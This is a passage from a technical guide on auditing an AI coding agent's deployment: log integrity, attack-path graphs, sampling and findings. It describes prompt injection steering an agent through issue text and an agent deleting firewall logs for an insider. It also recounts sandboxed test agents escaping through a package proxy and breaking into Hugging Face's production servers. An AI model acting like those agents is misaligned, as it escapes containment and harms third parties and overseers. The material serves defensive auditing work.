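Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of about one million (2²⁰) records, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The company can use such a proof to show a customer a single record without showing the others. Sigstore's public signing log has the same structure.

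The example's log store builds a hash tree, and what it copies every minute is now the tree's root. Each audit record stores message content only as a hash, so the company can delete the content after 90 days and the tree stays valid. The company adds a random value to the content before hashing it so that no one can guess a short text, such as an email address, and confirm the guess from the hash.

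A valid proof shows that a record hasn't changed since the log store added it and saved the root. It can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If a call bypasses the gateway, the store never receives a record of it, and the proofs for the records it does have still succeed. A false record also gets a valid proof if it was false when it arrived. A gap in the gateway's sequence numbers, such as a jump from 4,017 to 4,019, shows that a record got lost on its way to the store, but a call that bypassed the gateway leaves no gap because it never got a number.

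### Testing for missing records

The best way to look for missing records is to compare the logs of two programs that record the same events separately. If the gateway's log for one day contains 10,000 forwarded calls, but the three tool servers together recorded 10,012, at least 12 calls need explaining.

The comparison has to leave out calls that the gateway refused. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a commercial gateway that makes these calls easy to exclude by marking each call as completed, failed or denied by policy. Like the example's gateway, it automatically records only the calls that pass through it.

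The auditor matches calls by identifier because comparing totals can miss unmatched calls on both sides. If the tool servers recorded 12 more calls than the gateway, but 10 of the gateway's calls never reached a tool server, then 22 of the tool servers' calls have no match. Suppose instead that all the gateway's calls have a match, and the 12 extra calls turn out as follows.

| Calls | What the auditor finds | Explanation |
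|---|---|---|
| 7 | The same identifier as another call | The tool server counted a repeated attempt twice |
| 3 | A gateway record from just before midnight | The call belongs to the previous day's total |
| 2 | No gateway record on any day | Someone bypassed the gateway, or the gateway failed to record a call |

The last two calls are enough to fail the first objective. The network log can show which address contacted the tool server, and therefore which explanation is right.

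Logs with identical totals can still be incomplete, since both programs can miss the same event. An intruder who copied the repository token could use it without going through either program. The auditor therefore compares the logs with the repository's history. If the history lists 31 pull requests under the token and both logs show 30, somebody may have used the token elsewhere. Comparing the gateway's count of model requests with the provider's usage page could reveal a stolen API key.

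### Auditing the records

#### Trying to delete them

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

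The auditor makes these attempts from a test run with the agent's identity, then repeats them with each tool server's identity.

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite a test record | Refused |
| Shorten the retention period to one day | Refused |
| Stop the log collector or change where it sends records | Refused |
| Add a record in the gateway's name | Refused |
| Make a valid tool call while the log store is stopped | Refused |

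The auditor tries to shorten the retention period because a shorter period deletes records without anyone using the delete command. Acting as an administrator, the auditor also tries to alter a record on a test copy. If the change succeeds, the next comparison with a saved root should raise an alert.

#### Reconstructing an incident

The auditor picks an old incident, or an ordinary pull request if there hasn't been one, and gives the records to an engineer who wasn't involved. Within four hours, the engineer has to answer these questions from the records alone:

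- Who assigned the issue, and who approved which calls?
- What had the agent read before it made the change?
- Which image, system prompt and policy version were in use?
- What else did the run change?

A model can act differently on the same prompt, so running the agent again can't replace the records. The auditor compares the answers with what the people involved remember and with the repository's history. If the engineer can't answer the second question because the 90-day retention period has ended, the company has to decide whether to keep content longer.

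Some companies use an agent to search their logs. This agent will read the same hostile text that misled the agent being audited, so it should have no tools that change anything or send data out.

#### Searching for secrets

The secret scan now has to cover the content store too, where its results show how well redaction works. In the test run, the auditor puts one marked fake key in an issue, one in a tool result and one in an error message. The error message is included because error messages often go through different code, as the credentials in LiteLLM's guardrail records did.

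#### Checking retention and clocks

The auditor checks that 89-day-old content is still there and that 91-day-old content is gone, including from the backups.

To check that the clocks agree, the auditor sends one marked call through all the programs and compares the times they record. Suppose the gateway's clock is three seconds ahead and 40 runs each make four calls a minute. That is 160 calls a minute, or about eight every three seconds, so an investigator who matches network connections to calls by time alone could pick the wrong call. The tool server would also appear to have received calls before the gateway forwarded them.

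### The register rows

The first two rows replace the earlier row for the log store. The content store's availability grade is LOW because staff can identify which runs to stop from the audit records alone.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records | Log store on the company cluster, plus a copy in a separate cloud account | Head of security operations | Every call that the gateway forwards has a record; nobody can alter or delete one for one year; only the agent's developers and security engineers can read them; searches work again within four hours of an outage, even if the cluster is down | C MODERATE, I MODERATE, A MODERATE, Acc HIGH | Compare one day's calls at the gateway, tool servers and repository; try to delete a test record as the agent and as an administrator; reconstruct one incident | 15 January 2027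 |
| Message content | Content store in a separate cloud account, plus backups | Head of security operations | Only security engineers with an open incident can read it, for eight hours per request; nobody can alter it; it contains no usable secret; every copy is gone after 90 days | C HIGH, I MODERATE, A LOW | Read it as a developer and with an expired request; search for marked fake keys; look for content that is 91 days old | 15 January 2027 |
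| Saved roots of the log | Separate cloud account | Head of security operations | A new root arrives every minute; no cluster administrator can change one; a mismatch raises an alert within 15 minutes | C LOW, I MODERATE, A LOW | Alter a record on a test copy and time the alert; try to replace a root as a cluster administrator | 15 January 2027 |
| Telemetry settings | Gateway and log collectors | Head of platform engineering | Changes to capture, redaction, retention or destination need two engineers' approval; all clocks agree to within 100 milliseconds | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Try to change the destination with one approval; send a marked call and compare the recorded times | 15 January 2027 |
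| Prompts kept by the model provider | Provider's systems | Head of developer tools | They contain no usable secret; the provider deletes them within 30 days | C HIGH, I LOW, A LOW | Send decoy credentials from a test account and watch for their use; ask the provider for evidence of deletion | 15 January 2027 |

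## Tracing how one asset opens others

The register grades most assets separately, which can be misleading. It leaves out the machine that tests pull requests, because losing it for a day would only delay some tests. But if that machine can also sign software, whoever controls it can replace the agent. The company needs a map of how control of one asset leads to control of others.

The map is a directed graph. Each asset is a node, and an edge from u to v means that someone who controls u can read, change or use v. The reach of u is every other asset that someone can get to by following edges from u, in any number of steps. A short search finds it:

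```
reach(start):
    found = {start}
    to_check = [start]
    while to_check is not empty:
        u = remove one asset from to_check
        for each edge from u to v:
            if v is not in found:
                add v to found and to to_check
    return found without start
```

The search looks at each edge at most once, so it is fast even with thousands of assets.

### The example's graph

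In the deployment's first design, one build runner (the machine that runs pipeline jobs) tested pull requests and also signed and published the agent's image. The cluster started whatever image had the current tag and a valid signature. This graph has eight assets and ten edges. The agent context is everything the model reads during a run.

| From | To | Reason for the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Agent context | The agent reads the issue |
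| Agent context | Repository token | Hidden instructions can steer how the agent uses the token through the tool server |
| Repository token | Workflow file | A pull request can change this file, which lists the pipeline's steps |
| Repository token | Build runner | The runner runs a pull request's tests before anyone reviews them |
| Workflow file | Build runner | The runner carries out the steps in the file |
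| Build runner | Signing key | The runner signs images |
| Build runner | Registry | The runner publishes images |
| Signing key | Running image | The cluster trusts images signed with this key |
| Registry | Running image | The cluster downloads its images from here |
| Running image | Agent context | The image contains the harness, which assembles the context |

The last edge closes a loop of seven assets. Someone who controls any one of them can reach the other six, and someone who controls the issue text can reach all seven.

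The company now gives each asset the highest FIPS 199 grade found among that asset and the assets it reaches. The running image is graded HIGH and the other seven assets all reach it, so all eight are now HIGH, including a customer's bug report. The owners of the token, the key and the registry had already allowed for what those assets open, so the rule raises only the issue text, the agent context, the workflow file and the build runner.

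### Moving signing to an isolated job

Suppose the company moves signing and publishing to a separate release job that accepts only source code reviewed by engineers. That change removes the edges from the build runner to the signing key and the registry.

| Asset | Own grade | Reach before | Reach after | Inherited grade before | Inherited grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | LOW | 7 | 4 | HIGH | HIGH |
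| Agent context | MODERATE | 6 | 3 | HIGH | HIGH |
| Repository token | HIGH | 6 | 2 | HIGH | HIGH |
| Workflow file | LOW | 6 | 1 | HIGH | MODERATE |
| Build runner | MODERATE | 6 | 0 | HIGH | MODERATE |
| Signing key | HIGH | 6 | 5 | HIGH | HIGH |
| Registry | HIGH | 6 | 5 | HIGH | HIGH |
| Running image | HIGH | 6 | 4 | HIGH | HIGH |

The issue text now leads only to the agent context, the repository token, the workflow file and the build runner. The issue text is still rated HIGH because the token is HIGH. The release job is a new asset, and whoever controls it can reach everything in the table except the issue text, but far fewer people and programs can influence it than could influence the old runner.

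The two edges disappear only if all of these assumptions hold:

- The release job shares no machine, cache or credentials with the build runner. The TanStack attackers got from one job to another through a shared cache.
- The release job takes its own steps from reviewed files, so a pull request can't change them.
- The repository token can't approve or merge a pull request, or change the rule that requires a review.
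- The company has replaced the signing key and publishing credentials that the old runner could use.
- Reviewers reject harmful changes.

The auditor can test the first four. The fifth will sometimes fail, and the release job will then give the harmful code a genuine signature. So there is still a path from the issue text to the running image, but it now depends on a person's mistake.

### Choke points and minimum cuts

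A choke point is an edge that many attack paths pass through. BloodHound, a tool that maps permissions in Microsoft's Active Directory and other identity systems, ranks edges as choke points on the way to the most important assets, which it calls Tier Zero. According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), if v can reach a Tier Zero asset, the score of an edge from u to v is the number of assets that can reach u.

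With the running image as Tier Zero, nine of the ten edges in the first design score 7. The tenth, from the issue text, scores 0 because nothing else leads to the issue text. But the nine edges are not equally useful to remove. Removing the edge from the agent context to the repository token would stop a customer from reaching the running image, while removing the edge from the build runner to the signing key would still leave a path through the registry. The scores would probably vary more in a company with thousands of accounts, but a high score still wouldn't show whether another path avoids the edge.

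A minimum cut answers that question. It is the set of edges that can be removed with the least work to leave no path from one chosen asset to another. Suppose the company estimates that separating the issue text from the running image would take these amounts of engineers' time, in hours each month.

| Cut | Edges removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent from reading customers' issues | 1 | 200 |
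| Stop the agent from using the repository | 1 | 200 |
| Approve workflow changes (10) and every test of a pull request (60) in advance | 2 | 70 |
| Isolate signing (8) and publishing (4) | 2 | 12 |

Isolation takes the least work of any cut, even though it removes two edges. Approving only the workflow changes would take 10 hours, but that isn't a cut, because the runner would still run the pull request's tests.

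*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents with a hidden compromise that a later message triggers. The compromise can spread by several routes, so blocking one can look like a complete defense while others remain open. One authorization check outside the agents could stop the harmful action on every route. If the company can't guarantee that check, it has to block all the routes. According to the paper, some ways of blocking a route are harder to enforce than others. In the example, the company can enforce isolation with fixed rules, but it can't make reviewers notice every harmful change.

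Removing an edge can also break legitimate work. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that administrators may have to do an audit before revoking a permission. They can instead leave the permission in place and monitor its use.

*Airlock* (2026) calculates minimum cuts during an incident. Its graph stays small because it includes only running tasks, unread results and pending actions, not finished work. The system looks for the least disruptive way to separate compromised agents from the rest before their pending actions take effect. The example company doesn't need this because it can tolerate stopping all 40 runs. A company whose agents handle urgent work might prefer to stop only three.

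### Attack graphs for agents and machine identities

Security researchers have long drawn similar graphs for computer networks. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) credits Phillips and Swiler with introducing the approach, and Sheyner and colleagues with generating the graphs automatically. In some of these graphs, each node is a state of the whole network, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of assets grows. Eight assets, each either under an attacker's control or not, have 2⁸ = 256 possible states, and 200 assets have 2²⁰⁰.

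*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses the alternative, which has one node for each condition, such as "the attacker can use the signing key". It extends MulVAL, an open-source tool that works out what an attacker could do from a list of facts about a system and a list of rules. A rule for the signing key example would be that an attacker who can use the key and write to the registry can change the running image. *ATAG* adds facts about which agents take user input, which tools each agent can run, and whether agents communicate directly or through memory. The paper includes graphs generated for a trip planner and an automatic email responder.

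A company can collect some of these facts automatically. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds a graph from an agent's source code and checks whether text from a prompt can influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. It can also list each agent's prompts, models, tools and memory, which would help with the inventory.

Identity systems are another source of edges. BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version, added AWS and Microsoft's agent identities in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026). It already covered GitHub, Okta and other systems. Covering several systems matters because the example's path runs through a repository, a build service, a registry and a cluster, and each system's own permission list shows only part of it. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*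 (2026), by the vendor SpecterOps, describes edges that are easy to miss. For example, a user with few permissions may be able to start an agent that acts with its maker's identity, and whoever compromises one template for agent identities may gain access to several agents.

Edges also appear and disappear over time. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) studied the permissions of machine identities at a large Microsoft Azure customer and found persistent escalation patterns that a snapshot can't show. The company therefore also adds edges from the permission-change records it already checks for the management plane.

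A path in such a graph is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that an attack would work. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) states this limit of its own method for finding agents whose permissions seem reasonable separately but are dangerous in combination.

### When every asset becomes HIGH

Inherited grades soon mark everything HIGH, as the high-water mark does and as happened in the first design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar difficulty, label explosion, in systems that track where data came from. A model's output has to take the labels of everything the model read, so every piece of data soon has every label and the labels are useless.

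The company can reduce the problem by putting conditions on edges. An attacker who wants to run new code needs both the signing key and the registry, but the plain graph gives each its own edge to the running image, as if either were enough. *SPEAR* (2025) points out that researchers often use AND-OR graphs for this reason. An AND condition removes the path from the signing key alone, but an attacker who has only the registry can still reach the running image in a limited way, by moving the tag back to an older version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. That edge stays until the cluster checks a list of approved versions.

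A condition can also limit what someone can do with an asset. For example, the tool server lets each run use the repository token only to open a pull request in one repository. If the company makes that permission a separate node and grades it MODERATE, the edge from the issue text leads to that node instead of the whole token. With signing isolated, the issue text's inherited grade then falls from HIGH to MODERATE. If the tool server's check has a bug, the edge to the whole token returns.

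*MESA* (2026) sorts the channels between agents by what an attacker needs to use them. An outsider can shape some messages directly, while shaping others requires write access to a database or control of an internal agent. In its tests, attacks on internal channels did the most damage, and attacks on the more exposed ones succeeded less often. Leaving out internal channels just because they are hard to reach would therefore be a mistake.

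Edges can also have likelihoods. In *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023), an attacker who tries to pass an edge can succeed, fail and try another edge, or be detected, which ends the attack.

P(success) = 1 − P(detection) − P(failure)

Suppose a reviewer merges 2 percent of harmful pull requests, rejects 97 percent as ordinary bad code, and recognizes 1 percent as an attack and stops the agent. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can make up to 50 of them has a 0.02 × (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) / 0.03 = 52 percent chance of success, compared with 2 percent for a single attempt. With no limit on attempts, the chance approaches 0.02 / 0.03 = 67 percent. If the reviewer recognized 20 percent as attacks and still merged 2 percent, the chance would never exceed 0.02 / 0.22 = 9 percent. Rejecting bad code is therefore much less useful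 against a persistent attacker if nobody investigates why it keeps arriving.

These likelihoods are guesses, and a wrong guess could hide a serious path. The company keeps each asset's own grade in the register and its inherited grades, with and without conditions, in the graph. It first tests the assets whose own grade differs most from the inherited one.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents in isolated sandboxes could attack software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concludes that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks.

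| Link | What an inventory could have shown |
|---|---|
| Research workloads to a shared package proxy | The whole link, since workloads needed the proxy to get software and many shared one credential |
| Package proxy to the public internet | That the proxy had connections the workloads lacked, but not the unknown flaws that let agents use them freely |
| Public internet to exposed third-party credentials | Little from OpenAI's side; Hugging Face could have searched for its users' leaked credentials |
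| Exposed credentials to production servers | That these servers processed files from users, but not the flaws that let agents take control |
| Production servers to other internal systems | Which further credentials each server could read |

At OpenAI, the asset was the package proxy, and the unmet objective was to block every route from sandboxed workloads to the internet. At Hugging Face, the assets were production credentials, and the unmet objective was to prevent a server that processes users' files from being used to access other systems.

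The first link would have been the easiest for OpenAI's inventory to show. Even without knowing about a flaw, a reviewer could have seen that many workloads shared a credential for a proxy service with wider network access than their own. That would have led to the question of what else the proxy could reach. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a large research environment probably has many similar services.

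After agents compromised the proxy in June, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed the tests on 7 July. These fixes left a route from the workloads through the proxy to the internet, and a day later agents used it by exploiting a different flaw in the proxy. After the July incident, OpenAI removed the proxy from that environment. Willison (2026) reports that the proxy software's release notes list eight flaws, which suggests that fixing them one at a time would not have been enough.

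In Hugging Face's systems, the agents went from one server to administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours. According to OpenAI, a production server's account could read a credential for a tool that managed cluster access, and that tool gave access to about 54 destinations. A search of the permission graph could have shown this path before the attack. But attackers don't necessarily change everything they can reach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its container images and published packages were clean.

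OpenAI's own systems had a similar weakness. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

#### Edges that depend on an unknown flaw

An inventory can show where an undiscovered flaw would do the most harm. The invented company draws a dashed edge wherever a program it doesn't trust can send requests to a service with more access than the program has. It then finds the smallest number of dashed edges on any path to a HIGH asset. Zero means existing permissions are enough to reach the asset, and one means a single undiscovered flaw would open the path.

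In the example, the agent context is one dashed edge away from the model provider's API key, because every run can contact the gateway and the gateway has the key. The company can't remove the gateway, so it gives the gateway as few other secrets and network connections as possible.

In its new design for its research systems, OpenAI assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. That would cover paths with one dashed edge, but the July path needed flaws at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into "attack paths that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". The company therefore deals with the paths that need one flaw first, then looks for easy ways to block those that need two.

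### The register rows

The graph showed that the register had no row for the build runner, which now only runs tests. The graph itself also needs a row in the register, because attackers use such maps too. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* makes this point about BloodHound.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
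| Build runner for tests | Build service | Build engineer | It can't sign or publish images or change the release job's cache; every test starts on a clean machine | C MODERATE, I LOW, A LOW | From a test job, request a signature, upload an image and try to change the release cache; look for files left by an earlier test | 15 January 2027 |
| Asset graph | Security team's restricted storage | Head of security operations | Only the security team can read it; it includes every permission change within one day; someone reviews each new path to a HIGH asset within one week | C HIGH, I MODERATE, A LOW | Read it as a developer; grant a harmless test permission for ten minutes and look for the new edge | 15 January 2027 |

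## Carrying out the audit and judging the result

The register now has nearly 50 rows, each with an objective and a test. In an audit, someone runs these tests, decides what the results prove and checks that the owners repair what failed. The example company's audit has seven steps:

1. Scope: the auditor covers everything the code-maintenance agent depends on, including the parts that suppliers run, and lists anything the audit leaves out.
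2. Criteria: the auditor saves a copy of the register, so that nobody can relax an objective after failing its test.
3. Evidence request: owners supply design documents and records. The auditor exports live settings and access lists directly, because an owner could tidy them first.
4. Tests: the auditor runs them and keeps the raw results.
5. Findings: the auditor writes up each failure, and the owner checks the facts.
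6. Repair: the owner fixes the cause by a deadline, or a manager with enough authority accepts the risk in writing.
7. Retest: the auditor repeats the failed test. A closed repair ticket isn't enough.

NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* recommends starting with checks whose results other checks need, and combining checks that use the same evidence. In the example, the clocks and the log store come first because every timed test relies on them. One export of the cluster's roles is enough for several tests. The stop drill comes last because it ends the runs that other tests use.

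### Documents, statements and live tests

SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing security controls, uses three methods: examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts SP 800-53A's procedures for organizations outside government that handle sensitive federal information.

The methods can give different answers. Take the objective that every service refuses the agent's workload identity within 10 minutes of revocation.

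| Method | What the auditor does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Studies documents, settings and records | The gateway's design document requires it to close each connection when the certificate expires |
| Interview | Talks to the people responsible | An engineer revoked a test identity in September, and the gateway refused it after eight minutes |
| Test | Uses the system under set conditions and compares what happens with what should happen | A run that was already connected kept making calls for 103 minutes after revocation |

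The design document was accurate until an upgrade on 12 November removed the setting that closes expired connections. The engineer missed the change because they had tried a new connection, which the gateway still refuses on time.

A test isn't always the best evidence, though. If the auditor too had tried only a new connection, all three methods would have supported the same wrong answer. A more thorough examination would have found the fault without a test, because the live settings no longer matched the design document. The interview helps explain the failure, since the engineer remembers the upgrade.

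Ross and Pillitteri split each requirement into separate statements. The first statements cover whether the organization has set any values that the requirement leaves open, such as a time limit. The auditor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| The company has set a time limit for revocation | Satisfied |
| The identity server stops renewing a revoked identity | Satisfied |
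| The gateway refuses new connections within the limit | Satisfied |
| The gateway refuses calls on open connections within the limit | Other than satisfied |

The deployment misses the objective if even one statement fails. "Other than satisfied" can also mean that the auditor couldn't get enough information. For example, if a supplier refuses to share its support staff's session records, the objective for support access has not passed.

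### Which criteria exist for agents

No official US audit criteria for agents are ready yet. The closest are overlays that NIST is writing for SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls, to adapt it to particular kinds of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalog leaves open.

NIST's main project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026. It had aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but on 2 December 2026 the page still listed only a concept paper and an outline. The outline is for predictive AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a loan.

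An auditor could use some other documents now, but each has limits.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA), contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, and some are easy to test. For example, before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown controls work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. However, the document concentrates on actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions produced by prompt injection count as instructed, so the document's definition of a control incident leaves out one of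 the example company's main threats.

NIST's ten tenets for agent identity are design principles, and Biometric Update reports that more detailed guidance will follow. ETSI's EN 304 223 does set requirements, but for AI systems in general.

AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for AI agents. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the scheme's consortium, describes more than 50 safeguards, quarterly third-party tests and an annual certificate. Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited to audit under the scheme, says auditors must review production code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Both sources have an interest in promoting AIUC-1, and arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the scheme is a commercial initiative driven by one small company.

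The prompts could show how often hidden instructions steer an agent. They are much weaker evidence of whether a signing key has been forgotten or an emergency account has stopped working. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should therefore ask which systems the auditor examined.

The example company uses its own register as the main criteria. It then checks the 17 families of requirements in Ross and Pillitteri's guide for objectives missing from the register. For example, when it reaches the personnel security family, it asks how soon a departing engineer must return the hardware key for the emergency account.

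### Checking everything or taking a sample

The auditor checks every row of the deployment's asset register, because there are few rows and the auditor can infer little about one asset from the result for another. Sampling makes sense when there are many similar items that take time to check.

Suppose the company has 2,000 secrets across all its systems, and it takes 20 minutes to check whether each one has an owner, suitable permissions and a working expiry date. Checking them all would take about 670 hours, while checking a random sample of 60 would take 20 hours.

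If all 60 pass, some of the other secrets may still fail. When a share p of all the secrets fail, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones all pass is about (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The company can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 5 percent of its secrets fail, but that could still be nearly 100 of them. To lower this limit to 1 percent, the auditor would need a sample of 299 with no failures. These figures hold only if the check never misses a fault. If it misses one in five, the limit for 60 passes rises to about 6 percent.

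These figures are not reassuring if four of the 2,000 secrets are signing keys, because there is an 89 percent chance that the sample misses all four. Even if all four failed, they would be only 0.2 percent of the secrets, far below the bound, but an attacker might need just one to replace the company's software. The auditor therefore checks every signing key and any other secret whose failure alone could do severe damage.

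NIST's overview describes three levels of coverage: a representative sample, a representative sample plus specific important items, and a "sufficiently large" sample. It gives no number for the last, so the auditor has to calculate one. Items the auditor added deliberately don't count towards the calculated sample of 60, because the calculation works only for random choices. For the same reason, owners can't choose which of their secrets the auditor checks.

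A sample also includes only secrets already on the list, so a perfect result doesn't rule out an unrecorded key in an old chat message.

If one of the 60 fails, the upper bound rises to about 8 percent, but the cause matters more than the new figure. A broken renewal program may have affected hundreds of other secrets, and the company may be able to find them all with one search.

### A finding in full

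A finding should contain enough detail that an engineer who wasn't there could repeat the test. The auditor's finding on the revoked identity follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Every service refuses the agent's workload identity within 10 minutes of revocation |
| Result | Other than satisfied |
| Evidence | On 8 December 2026, the auditor revoked the identity on a test copy just after a renewal. The gateway refused new connections after 9 minutes and 50 seconds. On a connection that was already open, it accepted four calls a minute until the run ended 103 minutes after revocation. That was 372 calls after the limit. The production gateway has the same settings as the test copy, and both lack the rule that closes expired connections. The log extracts and both sets of settings are attached. |
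| Consequence | If an attacker hijacks the agent, revoking its identity may not stop runs already in progress. A run can last two hours, so 40 new runs could make up to 17,600 calls after the limit. They could read private code and open harmful pull requests. |
| Owner | Head of security operations, who owns the gateway's settings |
| Temporary measure | Until the repair, anyone who revokes the identity also uses the stop controls |
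| Deadline | 18 December 2026 |
| Retest | By 22 December, a different auditor repeats the test with new and open connections on a test copy, then with one harmless production run. The company repeats it after every gateway upgrade. |

The retest checks whether the objective is met as well as whether the missing setting has been restored, because the owner might restore the setting on one copy of the gateway and forget another, or the new version might ignore it.

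The owner can dispute the evidence but can't close the finding by changing the limit from 10 minutes to two hours. If the company wants a longer limit, the owner of the identity has to agree, and the register should record why.

### Ranking findings by grade and reach

The auditor starts with the grade of the property that failed, which may be lower than the asset's highest grade. A leak of the system prompt, for example, would be a LOW finding despite the prompt's HIGH integrity grade.

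The auditor then uses the asset graph to find which other assets the failure could expose. The table is based on the version of the graph without conditions on its edges.

| Finding | Grade of the failed property | Other assets within reach | Highest grade among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A revoked identity works on open connections | HIGH | Repository token, workflow file, build runner | HIGH |
| The webhook secret is in an old chat message | MODERATE | Agent context, repository token, workflow file, build runner | HIGH |
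| Log searches took six hours to restore instead of four | MODERATE | None | None |
| The metrics database password is 45 days old instead of at most 30 | LOW | Cluster metrics | LOW |

The company ranks the four findings by the higher of their two grades and breaks ties with the grade of the failed property, which gives the order shown. If the company ignored reach, the leaked webhook secret would tie with the slow log recovery, even though someone with the secret can start runs with forged notices.

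The number of assets within reach is a poor basis for ranking because it depends on how finely somebody divided the graph. Recording the repository token's five permissions as separate assets would raise the count without changing the danger.

Findings can also combine. For example, if the auditor discovers that the build runner can write to the release job's cache, an attacker with the webhook secret could then reach the agent's running image. The company therefore adds every open finding to the graph as an edge and recalculates the ranking whenever it adds a new one.

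### How quickly results go out of date

Suppose the company changes a prompt, tool or permission three times a day, and each change has a 1 percent chance of breaking an objective. If nobody checks the objectives, the chance that at least one has failed is 50 percent after 23 days and 93 percent after 90. The 1 percent is a guess, but a quarterly audit of a deployment that changes daily will often be out of date well before the next audit.

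Each result should therefore name the versions that the auditor tested, such as the image digest, the prompt hash and the policy version. When one of them changes, the result no longer counts as current until someone repeats the test. The company uses this schedule:

| When | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Continuously | Live settings, roles and tool descriptions against the approved versions; tool servers' logs against the gateway's; any use of decoy credentials |
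| After each change | The tests for the changed asset and the assets within its reach |
| Every three months | Stop drills, revocation, recovery from backups, replacement of secrets, a sample of human approvals |
| Every year, and after a major redesign | Whether the objectives, grades and owners are still right |

Continuous checks find faults sooner. A fault that is equally likely to appear at any time goes unnoticed for an average of 45 days if checks run every 90 days, and 12 hours if they run daily. But a program can only compare a result with one that somebody has already defined, so a person still has to decide whether a 10-minute limit is still sensible or whether a new kind of asset needs a row.

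The checking programs can also stop working, and people may then mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of faults. To test the programs, the auditor asks the owner of one checked setting each week to add a harmless fault, such as a role binding that grants no permissions, and measures how long the alert takes to arrive. NIST, NSA and CISA include validating monitoring systems among their ten practices.

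### The auditor's independence and access

The head of security operations owns the vault, the gateway's settings and the audit records, so the security operations team shouldn't judge whether they are secure. The example company gives the audit to its internal audit team, which owns none of the assets it tests. A smaller company could have owners test each other's assets and hire an outsider to test those graded HIGH.

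The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with powerful permissions. Outside reviewers have less reason to protect a colleague, but they know the deployment less well and may depend on the company for their next contract. It helps if the reviewers report to someone who doesn't own the assets.

The auditor needs to read settings and logs from almost every part of the deployment, which makes the auditor's account a valuable target. The account therefore can't change anything in production. If a test requires a production change, such as revoking a real identity, the asset's owner makes it while the auditor watches. The head of platform engineering approves each period of access, and the system records any refusal so that an owner can't quietly obstruct the audit.

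If the company uses an agent to run tests, the agent should work only on a test copy. The Vanguard USA quotes similar advice from NIST, NSA and CISA that AI systems be allowed to attack a company's controls only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

The audit adds two rows to the register.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
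| Auditor's access | Sign-in service | Head of internal audit | It can't change production or read usable secrets; it works only during an approved audit, for eight hours per request; auditors can't alter the record of its use | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW, Acc HIGH, Rev HIGH | Try to change a harmless production setting; use an expired request; try to delete a record of access | 15 January 2027 |
| Findings and evidence | Restricted storage outside the cluster | Head of internal audit | Only auditors and the affected owners can read them; nobody can alter a finding without leaving a record | C HIGH, I MODERATE, A LOW | Read one as a developer; change a test finding and look for the record | 15 January 2027 |

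### The objection that audits reward paperwork

An owner can write a convincing policy in an afternoon, but repairing the gateway may take weeks. If the auditor mostly reads documents, owners will put their effort into writing them. NIST seems to be aware of this problem. Its announcement of a draft of SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), describes assessments as "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

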